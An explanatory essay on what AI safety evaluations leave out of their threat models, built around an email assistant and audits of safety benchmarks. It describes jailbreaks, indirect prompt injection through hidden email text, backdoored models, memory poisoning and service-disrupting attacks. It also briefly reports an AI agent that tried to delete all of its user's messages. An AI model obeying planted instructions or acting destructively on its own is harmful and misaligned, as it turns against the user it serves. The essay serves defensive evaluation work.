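# Threat models that AI safety evaluations leave out

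## What a threat model is and who can cause harm through an AI system

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system causes harm or lets someone else cause it. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to write replies and, increasingly, to operate other software. Developers evaluate models before releasing them, and government institutes and outside researchers run their own evaluations. Some evaluations are open-ended, and experts probe a model for days and record what they find. Others are benchmarks, which have a fixed set of tasks and a score, so anyone can rerun them on later models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, describes evaluations as structured tests and says that judging risk from their results requires expert analysis and attention to context.

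Every safety evaluation assumes some source of harm, even if its designers don't write the assumption down. A threat model is a written statement of that assumption, and AI researchers took the term from computer security. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Security Considerations Guidelines*, told the people who write Internet standards to state what information, computing power and control of the system an attacker has. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, also asks who the attackers are and what they want. For AI systems, it helps to split the threat model into six parts: who acts, what they want, what channel they use to reach the system, what they know, what resources they have, and who suffers the harm.

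An email assistant is a good running example because many people can reach it. Suppose an office manager at a small firm uses one to read and send mail. A software company, the operator, built it on a developer's model and wrote its standing instructions. When the office manager types a request, a wrapper program passes it to the model along with a list of tools (search the mailbox, open a message, send a message). The model replies with specially formatted text that names a tool, the wrapper runs the tool and returns the result, and this repeats until the model writes an ordinary answer. Rescorla points out that all this can happen without the user being notified. A model that acts through tools in this way is an agent.

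### The six parts, filled in

Suppose a fraudster wants the firm's invoices. The actor is a third party, meaning someone other than the user, the operator and the developer. The aim is to get the invoices forwarded, and the channel is a message to the office manager's inbox. The victims are the office manager, the firm and perhaps its customers. The threat model also includes the fraudster's knowledge and resources, which are easy to overlook and hard to specify.

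NIST (2025), the US standards agency, provides useful lists for two parts of a threat model, the attacker's aim and the channel. The four kinds of aim are making a system unavailable, making it work against its purpose, extracting private information, and getting around its owner's restrictions on its use. Channels are sorted by what the attacker controls, which may be some of the training data, the queries, the documents the model will read (the fraudster controls one), or the model itself.

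An attacker can have several independent kinds of knowledge. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) assumes the attacker fully knows the agent's design, including its prompt templates and tools, following Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that defenders should assume the enemy knows how the system works. The paper varies whether the attacker has the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or can only send it queries, and whether the attacker knows what task the user will give. A fraudster who doesn't know whether the office manager will ask for a summary of the inbox or for the dentist's phone number has to write an instruction that works in both cases. An attacker may also know about the victim. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), an insider differs from an outsider in knowing colleagues' names and current projects,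 which makes the insider's messages more convincing.

Resources are money, skill, time and the number of tries. The attacker in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) has no special privileges and can send as many queries as the service's rate limit allows. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck would find. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classifies attacks partly by how long they take, because an agent with long-term memory can store a planted instruction in one session and act on it in another session weeks later.

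An AI product can harm people who have never used it. Rescorla gives the example of software that transcribes medical visits, which involves at least five parties: the patient, the health care provider, the transcription company, the model's provider and the company that runs the health records. The patient's data is at stake, but the patient has no relationship with the transcription company.

### Who could cause harm with the email assistant

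The most obvious source of harm is the user. An office manager with a grudge, or a criminal who opened an account for the purpose, can have the assistant write a convincing fake bank notice and send it to two hundred pensioners. Users can also attack each other. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of autonomous agents, includes a "malicious tenant", someone with a valid account on a shared service who tries to reach other customers' data.

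Anyone who knows the office manager's email address could also cause harm, because the model reads incoming messages. The sender needs no account or password. NIST describes a message that gets the model to forward certain emails to the attacker, and another that gets it to send similar messages to everyone in the contact list, so that the attack spreads like a worm.

The operator sees the mail and writes the standing instructions. A dishonest operator could sell the contents or tell the assistant to recommend a paying partner whenever someone mentions insurance. Rescorla observes that users of a hosted service have no real way to verify what happens to their data, and he counts the model's supplier among the parties that may turn malicious. Security engineers know this problem from older software. In *The threats to our products*, an internal Microsoft paper, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) conceded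 that very little protects a system from its own administrator if that person "turns rogue".

Other people can attack an assistant before it is built. Developers gather training text from the open web, and NIST notes that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on a published list of training sources and replace their content. An attacker can also publish a doctored model and wait for an operator to build on it. The resulting assistant might behave well until a message contains a certain phrase, and then forward the whole mailbox. *Taming OpenClaw* adds people who tamper with plugins, such as a calendar add-on that the operator installs in good faith.

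A user in distress intends no harm to others and breaks no rule. Imagine that the office manager, at two in the morning, asks for help with goodbye letters to relatives and wants them sent at dawn. An assistant that writes the letters well has failed badly, even though every tool works and nobody has forged an instruction. Rescorla's cases in which no party is malicious include chatbots that encouraged people to harm themselves and others that reinforced a user's delusions over long conversations. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends that designers also plan for milder accidents, such as people treating a wrong answer as expert judgment.

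Finally, the model can do damage that nobody asked for. Rescorla mentions a Meta employee working on safety and alignment whose AI agent tried to delete all of the employee's messages. The aim in such a case is hard to specify, but the other parts of the threat model are easy to fill in. The channel is every tool the agent has, the knowledge is the entire mailbox, and the person harmed is the user. A tester can check for this behaviour without deciding whether the model had an aim.

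Whether the distressed user and the errant model belong in a threat model depends on the definition. Rescorla and Korver write only of attackers. Kohnfelder and Garg define a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect. A team that starts from the attacker will leave out both cases and may never notice. The broader definition suits AI systems better. Rescorla treats harm without malice under "safety" and harm with malice under "security", but admits that the distinction is not always clear. A user may push against a limit without knowing that it exists, and since models sometimes refuse innocent requests, people learn to ask again more insistently.

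### Why a jailbreak differs from an indirect prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, if the model refuses to write a phishing email for the office manager, he or she might ask again through a story. Rescorla reproduces a jailbreak of this sort, in which the user develops a persuasive character in a novel over a few prompts until the character writes the phishing email. The user is the attacker here, and the victims are the strangers who receive the email.

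In an indirect prompt injection, a third party tries to turn the model against its user by placing instructions in content the model reads. For example, an office manager asks an assistant to summarize unread mail, and one message contains an order to forward all invoices to an outside address. The order is in white text on a white background. The model receives the request and the message as one stream of text, and the markers between them don't reliably keep them apart, so it may follow the order. The user is the victim, and the attacker is whoever wrote the order, whether the assistant fetched the text or the user unknowingly pasted it in.

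Jailbreaks and prompt injections call for different defences. A request for a phishing email is objectionable whoever makes it, so a developer can train the model to recognise and refuse it. "Forward the invoices to this address" is a legitimate instruction when the office manager gives it, and a model that refused it would be useless for email. The model therefore needs to identify who gave the instruction, and a test of refusals doesn't measure whether it can. The responses after an attack also differ. NIST suggests that services might ban users whose intentions appear malicious, which makes sense for jailbreaks but would lock out the victim of an injection. Against injection, NIST lists training models to respect a hierarchy of trust, separating trusted from untrusted text, and letting models access untrusted sources only through well-defined interfaces.

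Attackers can put jailbreak tricks inside an injected message, as NIST notes, so a model that resists those tricks from its user might also resist some of them when they arrive in an email. But evidence of one kind of resistance doesn't establish the other, so each needs its own test.

The usual measure for both is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's aim. Suppose testers try 200 jailbreaks on the assistant and 2 produce a phishing email, and then send it 200 booby-trapped messages and 30 lead it to forward an invoice. The rates are 1% and 15%, and an operator who saw only the first would greatly underestimate how vulnerable the product is. To interpret a rate, one needs to know which attacker the test simulated and what counted as success.

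### What a typical benchmark item assumes

A typical benchmark item is one harmful request, such as "Write an email that tricks a bank's customers into revealing their passwords." The tester sends it as text in the user's role and records whether the model refuses. Such an item seldom comes with a threat model, but it implies one that can be described using the six parts.

| Part | What the item assumes | What the email assistant also faces |
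|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The user | A stranger who writes to the inbox |
| Aim | To obtain forbidden text | To steal mail, or to stop the assistant working |
| Channel | One typed message | Incoming mail, attachments, plugins, training data |
| Knowledge | None of the model's defences | A colleague's knowledge of current projects |
| Resources | One attempt, in plain words | Many attempts, reworded after each failure |
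| Who suffers | Somebody outside the conversation | The user |

The scoring rule also assumes that a refusal prevents the harm and causes none. This is reasonable for the phishing request, but not when an attacker wants to disable the assistant. NIST describes injected text that tells a model it may not use certain functions, or that makes it return an empty reply. A tester who counted every non-answer as safe would record these attacks as successful defences. The assumption can also be wrong for the person writing goodbye letters, for whom a curt refusal may be nearly as bad as compliance.

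### STRIDE

Computer security has a standard checklist of what can go wrong, called STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg introduced. The name stands for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (doing something that nobody can trace to you), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers that you shouldn't have). The forwarded invoices are information disclosure and a forged sender is spoofing, but none of the six categories fits the goodbye letters. The categories also overlap, and Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* says that the scheme is not a rigorous classification. The Frontier Model Forum lists it among the frameworks that AI companies use to model cyber threats. STRIDE classifies events but doesn't identify who caused them, so a team still needs the list of parties.

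### Declared and undeclared exclusions

No test covers everyone who could cause harm. Rescorla and Korver remark that nearly every security system is vulnerable to a sufficiently dedicated and resourceful attacker, and they say a threat model serves both to identify the threats that matter and to rule others out. They require authors to state "which attacks are out of scope (and why!)". Kohnfelder and Garg likewise accept that a product team might reasonably leave some denial-of-service attacks unaddressed, as long as it identifies them and gives its reasons.

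A declared exclusion is a source of harm that an evaluation says it does not test. *When Agents Remember Too Much* assumes a fully trusted user and secure accounts, so an operator can see that its results don't show what a thief could do with a stolen password. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) excludes people who manipulate training or edit the agent's code. Chu leaves out human misuse of AI, such as writing malware, explaining that a separate literature covers it. Once an exclusion is in writing, other people can dispute it. The 2003 guidelines assumed that the computers at each end of a connection were uncompromised, and Arkko and Farrell later revisited the guidelines' scope in a draft of proposed additions.

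An exclusion is undeclared when an evaluation omits a source of harm without saying so. For example, a benchmark that contains only typed requests but is called a general safety test leaves out people who send the system emails. An operator who reads only the score sees nothing to suggest that a test is missing.

A narrow test can be the right one, but declaring an exclusion doesn't make it harmless. If the email assistant only drafts text from what the office manager types and never opens the inbox, a test without hostile messages loses nothing, because no hostile message can reach the assistant. Once the operator switches on inbox reading, the same test no longer covers the product. Rescorla and Korver would not let Internet standards writers discuss only the threats on a local network, even if they said so openly. The two had seen protocols designed for closed environments end up on the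 open Internet, which led to serious vulnerabilities.

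## How leaving out an attacker changes a risk estimate

Before switching on an email assistant, an operator would like to know roughly how much harm it will do in a year. One way to estimate this is to take each attacker class (a group of possible attackers who share the same position and access, such as users or people who write to the inbox) and multiply three things: how many attacks the class attempts, what share of them succeed, and how much harm a success does. Adding up the classes gives the expected harm:

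$$H = \sum_c N_c \, p_c \, S_c$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of attempts per year by class $c$, $p_c$ is the attack success rate and $S_c$ is the average severity of a success. Risk analysts already use versions of this formula. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, and expresses the result in dollars of damage per year. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), gives a more general form with the same three quantities.

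A safety evaluation usually measures only $p_c$, and only for the classes it simulates. Anyone who reads the result as the safety of the whole product treats the term for every untested class as zero, usually without noticing. No term can be negative, so if the estimates for the tested classes are right, leaving out a class can make the total too low but not too high.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the users of an email assistant attempt 10,000 attacks a year, each doing 1 unit of harm if it succeeds. Third parties attempt only 1,000, but each successful attack does 50 units of harm because it exposes a whole mailbox. The operator can build the assistant on model A or model B.

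| Source of attacks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 2% succeed: 200 units | 1% succeed: 100 units |
| Third parties | 20% succeed: 10,000 units | 40% succeed: 20,000 units |
| Total | 10,200 units | 20,100 units |

A test that simulates only users measures 200 of model A's 10,200 units of harm, or about 2%. Model B looks safer on this test because it has half the attack success rate, but an operator who chose it for that reason would end up with about twice the total harm.

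This conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. Choosing B saves 100 units on users and costs an extra 10 units for every third-party attack, so B is the better choice only if there are fewer than ten such attacks a year. If a third-party success were no worse than a user's, the break-even point would be 500 attacks. An operator can often tell which side of such a line the product is on without being able to estimate anything precisely. (A review of 210 safety benchmarks, covered in the next section, makes a related calculation with real-world prevalence.)

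The formula is crude in other ways. Averaging severity can hide a rare disaster, and the success rate per attempt understates a persistent attacker's chance of eventually succeeding. Later experiments measure that chance directly.

### Do real rankings reverse?

Some models score very differently depending on which attacker the evaluation includes. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran the same 18 models through several benchmarks, including AgentHarm, in which a malicious user asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks, and InjecAgent, in which a third party plants instructions in what the agent's tools return. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best AgentHarm score (0.89) and the second-worst InjecAgent score (0.32). OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.42 on AgentHarm and had the best InjecAgent score (0.94).

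If 1 minus a model's score is roughly the attack success rate, Llama-3.1-8B does more total harm than GPT-4.1-nano once third-party attacks, weighted by severity, exceed about three-quarters of user attacks. Neither benchmark includes that ratio.

These two models are extreme cases. Across all 18, the published scores give a rank correlation of about −0.2 between the two benchmarks, so a model's resistance to its user barely predicts its resistance to strangers. This weak negative correlation isn't good evidence of a trade-off. Wang and colleagues thought they had found one between AgentHarm and a third benchmark when they had seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it vanished at 18 (+0.02). AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model may score well partly through incompetence. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis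 of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four benchmarks and measured agreement between the rankings at 0.10, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect. Twelve models are too few to rule out agreement.

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*. They gave 13 models a tool that an attacker controls and put the same malicious text either in the tool's output or in the description that the model reads before deciding whether to use the tool. Moving the text reversed which model was more vulnerable in 35 of the 78 possible pairs. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the output and 74.6% through the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. The attacker is a third party in both conditions, so the experiment shows the effect of leaving out an attack channel, not a class of attacker.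 Leaving out the description made little difference for most models. Taking the worse of the two channels, instead of the output alone, raised the success rate by a median of 1.4 percentage points. The mean increase was 9.1 points, largely because of two models.

Some reversals in model rankings are noise. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared six models under 12 wordings of the instructions given to the AI grader. The middle-ranked models swapped places, while the safest and least safe kept their ranks, so a reversal between two close scores is weak evidence of a real difference. Grader wording can't explain Sakib and colleagues' results, because they determined success by checking what the agent had done.

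The evidence is mixed on whether operators can guess the missing score from a model's general ability. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes two benchmarks of malicious tools in which more capable models were more vulnerable, apparently because they follow instructions better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found that more capable models tended to be less vulnerable in a large public competition, but the correlation was weak and could easily be chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3).

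### Who would attack, and what they would gain

Benchmarks rarely estimate how many attackers there are or how much harm they would do, even for the attackers they simulate. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a capability score can't stand in for a risk estimate without this analysis. They wrote 100 neutrally phrased prompts asking for small pieces of technical help an intruder might want partway through an attack, such as searching a Linux system for access keys. The three models they tested complied with 90% to 99% of the prompts and answered 33% to 55% correctly. The same models had complied with only 8% to 34% of a standard set of openly malicious requests.

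Lukošiūtė and Swanda rate the risk as moderate despite the 90% compliance rate. They think this sort of help speeds up known techniques but doesn't cut costs dramatically, let an attacker reach many more victims, or enable a complete novice to run an attack from start to finish. They make a similar point about phishing, where writing the email was probably never the hard part. Language models write fluent phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release.

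I would trust Lukošiūtė and Swanda's method more than their "moderate" rating, because the rating is a judgment rather than a calculation and concerns models that are now about two years old. They also say that a much more accurate model with open weights and no safety training would change their view.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, takes a similar position. It treats a capability as a source of risk whose harm depends on attackers' behaviour and targets' defences, and warns that ignoring how these interact can make an estimate too high or too low. Leaving out a whole class of attackers, by contrast, shifts the estimate in only one direction.

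### What zero successes can show

Testers sometimes report that no attack succeeded. Suppose they made $n$ independent attempts and the true success rate is $p$. The chance that every attempt fails is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open, known as the 95% upper bound:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So 300 attempts with no successes are compatible with a success rate of up to 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact figure as 299 and traces the result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

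In the invented example, 300 clean attempts by simulated users would cap the estimated harm from users at about 100 units a year. Those attempts don't test third parties, whose success rate could still be anything up to 100%, which would mean up to 50,000 units of harm a year. Lowering that limit below 200 units would take about 750 clean attempts by simulated third parties.

Repeating one kind of attack doesn't show how well a model resists another. In the experiment by Sakib and colleagues, GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks that arrived through tool output, which gives an upper bound of about 0.7% on their success rate. The bound should be a little higher, because the 403 attempts reuse the same tasks in different combinations and so aren't fully independent. When the same text arrived through the tool's description, 29.4% of attacks succeeded on average, roughly forty times the 0.7% bound.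 Results can also differ within a single class of attack. In *aiXamine* (2026), Gemini 3 scored about 95 and 96 out of 100 against two fixed families of jailbreak, but 20 against one that adapts to the model's replies.

Kaur treats sample size as one of three conditions for a sound inference. The test inputs must also resemble those in deployment, and the robustness must extend beyond the particular prompts tested. But Kaur also defends clean results as evidence when the suspected rate of harm is high enough to detect. For example, 520 clean prompts are strong evidence against a 1% rate, but they barely distinguish a 0.1% rate from a 0.05% rate.

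### How people respond to a narrow test

The formula treats its terms as fixed, but attackers and developers can react to whatever the test led someone to fix.

Attackers may switch to a route that isn't defended. If the operator halves the success rate of user attacks on model A, that saves 100 units, but the saving is gone if ten of the 10,000 user attacks become emails with planted instructions. So far, this rests mostly on argument rather than evidence that attackers switch. Sakib and colleagues calculate that an attacker who always picked the weaker of their two channels would succeed 46.5% of the time, against 37.5% through tool output alone, but this shows only what attackers could gain by switching. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose safeguards are easier to bypass, if those keep pace with closed ones. But in their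 phishing data, phishing dropped suddenly in 2023 and then stayed roughly stable. An industry group attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, a free domain-name service, so apparently not all attackers found another supplier. Whether attackers switch presumably depends on what the next route costs, and sending an email costs almost nothing.

There is more evidence that developers train towards what benchmarks measure, though it is indirect. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) found that DeepSeek models sometimes scored as safer under well-known jailbreaks than with no jailbreak, and attributed this to training against those jailbreak templates. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested over twenty models and found them strongest on the kinds of harm that researchers defined first. They infer that training data now covers these risks better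 than newer ones, such as those from autonomous agents. Models may also score worse on the newer risks because those tests are harder. Neither paper compares the same model with and without the suspected training, which would be needed to settle the cause.

A narrow test can also lead a developer to build safeguards against the wrong party. If the test includes only users as attackers, refusal training and account bans look worthwhile, though neither does much to stop an attack in a stranger's email. This is an argument rather than a measured result, but Sakib and colleagues have evidence of the same mistake with attack channels. On three models doing banking tasks, a defence that repeats the user's request cut attacks through tool output from 18.1% to 10.4%, while attacks through the tool's description rose from 51.1% to 54.6%. A developer who measured only attacks through tool output would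 have judged the defence a success and left the larger vulnerability unaddressed.

### Stating and defending the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose making developers put such omissions in writing. Their subject is tests for dangerous capabilities, which usually work by listing the ways a model could cause harm, designing simpler stand-in tasks, and checking whether the model can do them. If it can't, the developer concludes that the model is safe to deploy. For a model that already exists, that conclusion rests on three assumptions:

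- The evaluators have considered all the relevant routes to harm.
- A model that fails the stand-in task would also fail the dangerous one.
- The evaluators got the model to perform at its full ability.

The first assumption fails when an evaluation leaves out an attacker class. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify this assumption for malicious people, given enough expert help, but see much less hope of justifying it for a model acting on its own, which might find routes no human has thought of. They add further assumptions for forecasts about future models, such as that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to act.

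Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulation should require developers to publish these assumptions and defend them, with outside experts reviewing the defence. If the justification is inadequate, development should not continue. This second requirement is much more demanding. They concede that many of the assumptions can't currently be justified well, so a strict regulator would have to halt a lot of work. A reader who rejects that requirement can still accept disclosure, which is a small burden. The operator in the example would have learned from it that nobody had tested attacks by third parties. Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for cases where disclosure could point attackers to an untested route.

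Formats for specifying attackers already exist. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe for a particular use, and cites a template that names specific attackers, routes and targets. A safety case can still omit an attacker, and Jackson and colleagues point out that safety cases aren't meant to cover every risk.

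### When a narrow test is good enough

No test can cover everything, so it is reasonable to leave out attackers who can't change the decision. A rough check is to assume that every attack by the omitted class succeeds. If the resulting harm is still too small to matter, the omission is fine. In the invented example, the check gives 50,000 units, which is too much to leave out. Murray and colleagues state how they chose which attacks to cover. They favoured attacks that have been common in the past, and dropped unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates and cases where AI would add little. The preference for past attacks could miss new ones.

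The objection is weaker when other testers have managed to include the missing classes. *OSGuard* (2026) notes that an earlier benchmark, OS-Harm, covers deliberate misuse, prompt injection and the model's own misbehaviour in agents that operate a computer. This doesn't mean every benchmark should cover all three, but it would be hard for a developer to argue that doing so is impossible.

Narrow tests are also better for comparisons. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses the same hazards, graders and grading criteria with and without jailbreaks, so the difference in scores reflects the jailbreaks. The experiment by Sakib and colleagues covers only two channels and one main family of attack texts, which lets them attribute the reversals to the channel. Tests like these work well for checking whether a new version has got worse or whether a particular defence helps. They don't work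 for choosing the safest model for a product that faces other attackers. They also can't find attacks that nobody thought to include. Finding those takes open-ended red teaming, in which experts keep changing the attacks as they find new failures. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats narrow tests and red teaming as serving different purposes.

Finally, another layer of defence, such as a filter in front of the inbox, may cover the omitted class of attackers, which makes the model's weakness matter less. In the invented example, the filter would have to stop 99% of third-party attacks before model B became as good a choice as model A. It would also have to stop them regardless of which model is behind it, because a filter that catches only the clumsy attacks both models would have ignored adds no protection. This justifies a narrow test only if somebody has tested the other layer against the omitted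 attackers and checked how it affects ordinary tasks. Sakib and colleagues found one filter that stopped every attack through both channels by withholding tools from the model, but with it in place, the share of ordinary tasks the models completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%.

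## What audits of safety benchmarks found

An operator would have to read the paper behind each benchmark to find out which attackers its score leaves out, and there are hundreds of benchmarks. Two research groups have done much of this reading. One coded 210 benchmarks by hand, and the other placed six well-known ones on a grid of known attacks.

### What 210 benchmarks have in common

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, searched preprints and the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and fairness for papers with "benchmark" and a word such as "safety", "bias" or "adversarial" in the title or abstract. They coded the results in batches until they stopped finding new design patterns, at about 160 benchmarks, and continued to 210 to be sure.

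This method works well for finding out what kinds of practice exist, but less well for estimating percentages, because the 210 benchmarks aren't a random sample. The search was also broad, so it included tests of face recognition and self-driving cars as well as chatbots. The figures describe research benchmarks in general and may not apply to the few that a company runs before a release.

Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by how well people understand the risk being tested. Of these, 170 (81%) use tests prepared in advance for a documented harm, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new examples of a familiar failure, often by rewriting jailbreaks automatically. Five test for problems that researchers know from other fields but seldom treat as safety issues, such as a model receiving data unlike its training data. Only two revealed behaviour that nobody had predicted.

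This split doesn't separate benchmarks by who the attacker is. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test third-party attacks, but InjecAgent is in the group of 170 with tests of typed requests, while AgentDojo is in the group of 33 with the automated jailbreak tools. Two out of 210 is also not especially alarming, since finding unforeseen risks is a job for red teaming.

Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) come with a clear statement of which risks they don't cover, though some of the others got partial credit. (The main text has "the risks they uncover", which sounds like the opposite, but the coding notes explain that the item concerns risks not covered.) Benchmark designers are apparently much more willing to acknowledge some uncertainty in their scores, such as disagreement between graders, which they do for 198 of the benchmarks.

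Most of the benchmarks also don't measure severity. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only result is the share of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. So the typical benchmark measures only the success rate, one of the three quantities in the risk formula.

Yu and colleagues found that 143 benchmarks (68%) use a single question and answer, and 186 (89%) use fixed data. They didn't count benchmarks by language, input type or attacker, though the sample includes Chinese, Korean, French and Swedish tests, many of them about social bias. The review's accompanying checklist gives "English text only" as an example of an assumption designers should declare.

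### From failure rates to exposure

In an appendix, Yu and colleagues show how much a score can change once it takes account of what people ask for. They took refusal rates from AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, and multiplied each failure rate by how often that kind of request appears in WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot interactions:

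$$\text{exposure} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of real requests}$$

Judged by refusal rate, Claude 3 Sonnet looks about equally safe on sexual content (82.6% of prompts refused) and on violence and extremism (84.7%), but WildChat users requested sexual content far more often (5.93% of requests, compared with 0.79%). At these refusal rates, the model would produce unwanted sexual content in about 1.03% of all interactions and violent or extremist content in 0.12%.

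This weighting preserves the ranking of models within one category but can change it across several, contrary to what Yu and colleagues say. In their own results, averaged over the four categories in the appendix, Claude 3 Opus refused 85.1% of prompts and the small Llama 3 8B refused 82.9%. After weighting by real requests, Opus has the higher total exposure, at 2.0% against 1.4%, because it refused fewer of the sexual prompts. These are old models, but the same could happen with any pair.

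Weighting by frequency alone nearly removes self-harm from the total, because it accounts for only 0.05% of the requests, even though a single failure there could lead to a death. The appendix therefore adds severity in a second example, which estimates that copyright violations would cost a chatbot service with 1,000 daily users about $10,000 a year. This estimate is probably much too high, since it implies a lawsuit roughly every three years. The calculation bases the chance of being sued on the ratio of lawsuits to takedown notices, but copyright holders don't send notices about private chats that only the user has seen.

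About 1% of WildChat requests contained a well-known jailbreak pattern, which gives a rough idea of how often users attack. A collection of chats can't provide a similar estimate of how often strangers send hostile email.

### Six benchmarks on a grid of attacks

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, started from the attacks instead. They used a language model to extract attacks from 932 security papers published between 2023 and 2026, merged the duplicates and sorted the results into 507 types. They then arranged the types in a grid, with four rows for attackers' goals, adapted from STRIDE, and six columns for techniques, defined by which defence the attack gets around. The grid below shows the number of attack types in each cell and the benchmarks that test that cell.

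| Goal | Override instructions | Persuade | Disguise the request | Use images or sound | Plant instructions in content | Exploit model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden output | 78, HarmBench (partly) | 108, HarmBench | 125, HarmBench | 53, HarmBench (partly) | 0 | 13 |
| Unauthorised action | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45, InjecAgent and AgentDojo | 0 |
| Theft of information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0, InjecAgent and AgentDojo | 13 |
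| Disruption of service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench tests 18 ways of getting a model to produce forbidden output, so all the cells it covers are in the top row. It gets only partial credit for two of those cells, because only three of its methods use plain rewording and only two use images. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test planted instructions, aimed either at making an agent act or at stealing data. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT cover only cells that HarmBench already covers. Together, the six benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells.

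Iyer and colleagues also report that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common. HarmBench shares none with the other two, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells. Both therefore cover the fraudster who is after the firm's invoices. The catalogue lists no attacks of this kind, but only because nearly all planted instructions were sorted into the row for unauthorised actions, so a zero in the grid doesn't reliably mean that an attack is unknown.

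Of the 18 cells that none of the six benchmarks covers, 14 contain at least one catalogued attack. Those 14 cells hold 98 of the 507 attack types. Weighting each cell by its number of attack types raises coverage from 25% to about 80%. Iyer and colleagues reject this measure because benchmarks score higher on it by testing what researchers already study most.

That criticism is fair, and the 80% figure also overstates coverage because it treats all 125 ways of disguising a request as covered on the basis of ten HarmBench methods. The 25% figure gives a cell with one attack type the same weight as a cell with 125, so it doesn't measure risk, and the grid is better for finding gaps than for judging how serious they are.

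The six benchmarks date from 2023 and 2024, while some of the attack papers are from as late as 2026, so some gaps may only reflect the age of the tests. Old tests remain in use, though, and Wang and colleagues ran InjecAgent in 2026. A wider selection of benchmarks would probably have filled more cells. AgentHarm, which tests agents on harmful tasks, arguably belongs in the second row, because Iyer and colleagues place an attack there whenever it succeeds through an action.

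Iyer and colleagues' catalogue excludes 414 types of attack on training, which they consider a different threat model, so it doesn't cover people who poison data or tamper with a model. It also leaves out distressed users and misbehaving models, because every row involves an attacker with a goal. The researchers derived 106 of its 507 types from their own reasoning, and no paper in their collection describes them.

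All four authors work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products and stands to gain if customers believe existing tests are inadequate. This conflict of interest is a reason to check their choice of benchmarks and headline measure. It matters less for how they placed each benchmark, because they did this by hand from public documentation and anyone can repeat it.

### Attacks that disrupt the service

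The clearest gap is in the bottom row of the grid. None of the six benchmarks tests whether an attacker can make a system slow, expensive or useless, although 49 of the papers discuss such attacks.

Iyer and colleagues describe several attacks that work. OverThink made reasoning models generate up to 46 times as much reasoning before answering. ThinkTrap made responses take 100 times as long and cut a service to 1% of its normal capacity with only five requests a minute. CatAttack adds irrelevant text to a question, which tripled the models' error rate and made responses to 42% of queries much longer than usual.

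Tests for harmful content can't detect these attacks, because the model writes nothing harmful. Under OverThink, its answers stayed correct. If a stranger managed to send the email assistant a message with this effect, the office manager would still get an accurate summary, but the operator would pay more to run the assistant. The grid includes four ways to disrupt a service through planted content, such as instructions that trigger expensive tool calls.

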